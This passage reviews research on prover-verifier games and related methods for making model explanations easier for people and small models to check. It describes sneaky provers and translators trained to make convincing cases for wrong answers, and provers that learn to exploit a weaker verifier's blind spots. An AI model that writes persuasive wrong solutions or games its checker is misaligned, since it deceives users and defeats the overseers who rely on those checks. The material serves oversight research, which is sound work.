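The helpful prover loses more for an unconvincing right solution than for a mildly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put correctness first, but it worked less well. Under that rule, the two provers quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of looking for errors.

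Kirchner and colleagues call the two parts of the game's goal completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Both are needed because a verifier could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or be sound but useless by rejecting everything. Someone checking a highlighted route through a maze can achieve both, because every correct exit has a valid route and no wrong exit does.

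Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. In that version, the verifier commits to a strategy first, and the provers can produce any solution and respond as well as possible. Real models fall short of this, so the researchers could only test whether the verifier got harder to fool, and they found that it generally did. They trained new sneaky provers to attack verifiers from different rounds, and the attacks needed more training to succeed against later verifiers. Larger verifiers were also harder to fool.

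### What human judges could check

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. Right and wrong solutions were about equally common, and the contractors never learned whether they had judged correctly.

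For comparison, the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than the ones the model wrote before training.

Solutions from the game's helpful prover became easier to judge over successive rounds, but by the end the contractors judged them only about as accurately as solutions from the starting model. The game therefore kept solutions about as clear as before while the model became better at arithmetic.

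This clarity limited the gain in accuracy, an effect researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful prover got more problems right than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness training.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were clearer. They did not test whether that earlier model matched the game-trained model's 60% accuracy and was just as easy to check, in which case the game would have added nothing. They also never showed contractors an answer without a solution, so the experiment does not show how much even the clearest solutions helped.

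The evidence on misleading solutions is weaker. Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work in later rounds, as one would expect if tricks that fool a small model also fool people. But this result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call it potentially flawed because practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

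### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver to get as many answers right as possible, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, kept the solver's answer but rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it. A sneaky translator received the correct answer and tried to make a convincing case for a different one.

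| Model | Accuracy on school arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have lost much accuracy. It is less clear whether its rewrites are easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the rewrites became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but they did not test the rewrites with people.

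The comparison with the original game probably exaggerates the benefit. The gap in the table is 35 points, compared with 20 in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee point out that the prover in the original game cannot reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the lost accuracy. Letting it reason first might recover much of that accuracy without a separate translator.

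The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and 43% of the answers here were wrong. In the mathematical version of Kim and Lee's game, the translator earns more for a more convincing rewrite even when the solver is wrong, so the only protection is a verifier that nobody can fool. In the experiments, Kim and Lee reversed the reward for convincing rewrites of wrong answers, but gave the largest penalty to every rewrite that scored below average. A rewrite that exposed the solver's mistake would score lower and so tend to receive that penalty.

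The rewrites could therefore resemble the one-sided justifications in Palod and colleagues' study, which led people to accept more wrong answers. The verifier may keep the translator's rewrites from having this effect, but only a test with human readers can show whether it does.

### Rewriting a finished explanation

Zhu and colleagues tried to make explanations easier to verify without further training. In their experiments, a model rewrites an explanation but keeps its final answer.

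In reflect-and-rephrase, a method for maths, the model compares a solution with several other attempts at the same problem and notes where they disagree. It then rewrites the solution, stating doubtful steps tentatively and pointing out likely errors. For example, if a solution multiplies by 12 where most other attempts multiply by 11, the rewritten version would keep the original answer but include a warning about that step.

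The method for factual questions is called oracle-rephrase. A small model lists the claims in an explanation, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marks each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The small model then adds a visible note beside every claim that the stronger model did not mark as correct.

Zhu and colleagues compared these methods with three style changes: numbered steps, formal wording and shorter text. The table shows the range of changes in balanced verifiability across explanations from three small models.

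| Rewriting method | Competition maths | School arithmetic | General knowledge | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | −0.017 to +0.030 | −0.080 to −0.015 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other attempts | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.027 to +0.083 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Outside fact-checks | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

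Comparing attempts helped with maths but not reliably with facts. Attempts at a calculation often disagree where one has gone wrong. But if a model has learned a common misconception, it may repeat the mistake in every attempt, and the agreement between attempts will make the mistake look better supported.

The fact-checks helped because they added information that the small model lacked. But a rater who sees a note beside a claim is partly relying on the stronger model's judgment, and someone with access to that model could ask it the question directly. The result shows that pointing out errors helps raters reject wrong answers, but not how to get a reliable explanation from the best model available, since no stronger model can check it.

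Showing the reader only how many attempts agree with an answer, such as seven out of ten, could also be useful. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, so the gain may come from learning that the attempts disagree rather than from seeing which step is doubtful.

### Why better style and stated confidence did not help

Changing the style of an explanation adds no evidence. On school arithmetic it made things worse, with all three styles lowering the score for all three models by 0.06 to 0.19 on wrong answers that raters had first accepted. Tidying the text may have removed contradictions and clumsy passages that had hinted at a mistake. People also use such hints, as Si and colleagues' participants did when they noticed contradictions.

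This can be consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that interactive layouts helped students find faulty steps, because those layouts also made it easier to compare each step with the facts of the problem. In addition, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters, and these process all of the text however it is written. A clearer style could save a person effort, as highlighting did in the maze experiments, without helping a model.

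Zhu and colleagues also ranked explanations by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones in uncertain language, varying the proportion rewritten from none to all. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to its own text, the confidence stated in its output, and the probability it assigned to its answer being true. If confidence were a good guide, rewriting only the least confident explanations should have worked best. In most cases, rewriting all or none of them worked best, and the gain was usually less than 0.02.

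Zhu and colleagues conclude that models often do not know when they are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues' results were more encouraging, since wording that matched the model's confidence improved people's estimates. Part of the difference may be that Steyvers and colleagues asked people for a probability, while Zhu and colleagues' raters could only answer yes or no. If an answer is wrong, wording that lowers a reader's confidence in it from 90% to 60% improves the reader's estimate, but the reader would still say yes.

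Choosing among several explanations was no more successful. Zhu and colleagues sampled five responses to each question and tried eight ways of picking one, such as taking the longest or the one the model rated most likely to be right. None consistently gave more verifiable responses than picking at random. On competition maths, picking the response that Llama 3.1 rated most likely to be right raised accuracy by 4 points but lowered balanced verifiability by 0.05.

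### Small models as stand-ins for people

The prover-verifier game relies on the assumption that an explanation a small model can check will also suit a human reader. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well this assumption held in their experiment. If true, it is useful because a small model can judge millions of solutions, which people cannot do.

This result did not hold for every verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. In one solution to a problem about a father's age, the prover wrote many times that it would introduce "useful" concepts and notations, then gave the answer as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were also hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work at all, and that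 a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A developer could not have learned from the verifier's scores alone that people would find these solutions hard to read.

People and small models also have different limitations. A small model may get a multiplication wrong that a person could do on a calculator, but it can process a long solution that a person might lose patience with. Using a small model as the checker in training could therefore favour solutions with many tiny steps, which are easy to check individually but take a person too long to read. In Zhu and colleagues' study, written reasoning greatly improved the verdicts of small models that had to answer immediately, but not those of students.

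Most of the evidence that this kind of training helps people comes from the 75 contractors. They could presumably have solved school arithmetic problems with more time, so they resemble hurried readers more than people who don't know how to do the task. Zhu and colleagues used only language models to score their rewritten explanations. A more informative test would give people who cannot solve the problems either explanations from models with this training, explanations from models without it, or the answers alone.

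All these games also need problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on which solutions are right. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write clear solutions in subjects where nobody knows the answers, but they trained models on only one subject.

For some tasks, no amount of training on known answers can make a verifier both complete and sound. If a fake hotel review is an exact copy of a genuine one, the same argument that the review is genuine fits both. A verifier that accepts the argument will be wrong about the copy, and one that rejects it will reject a correct answer about the original.
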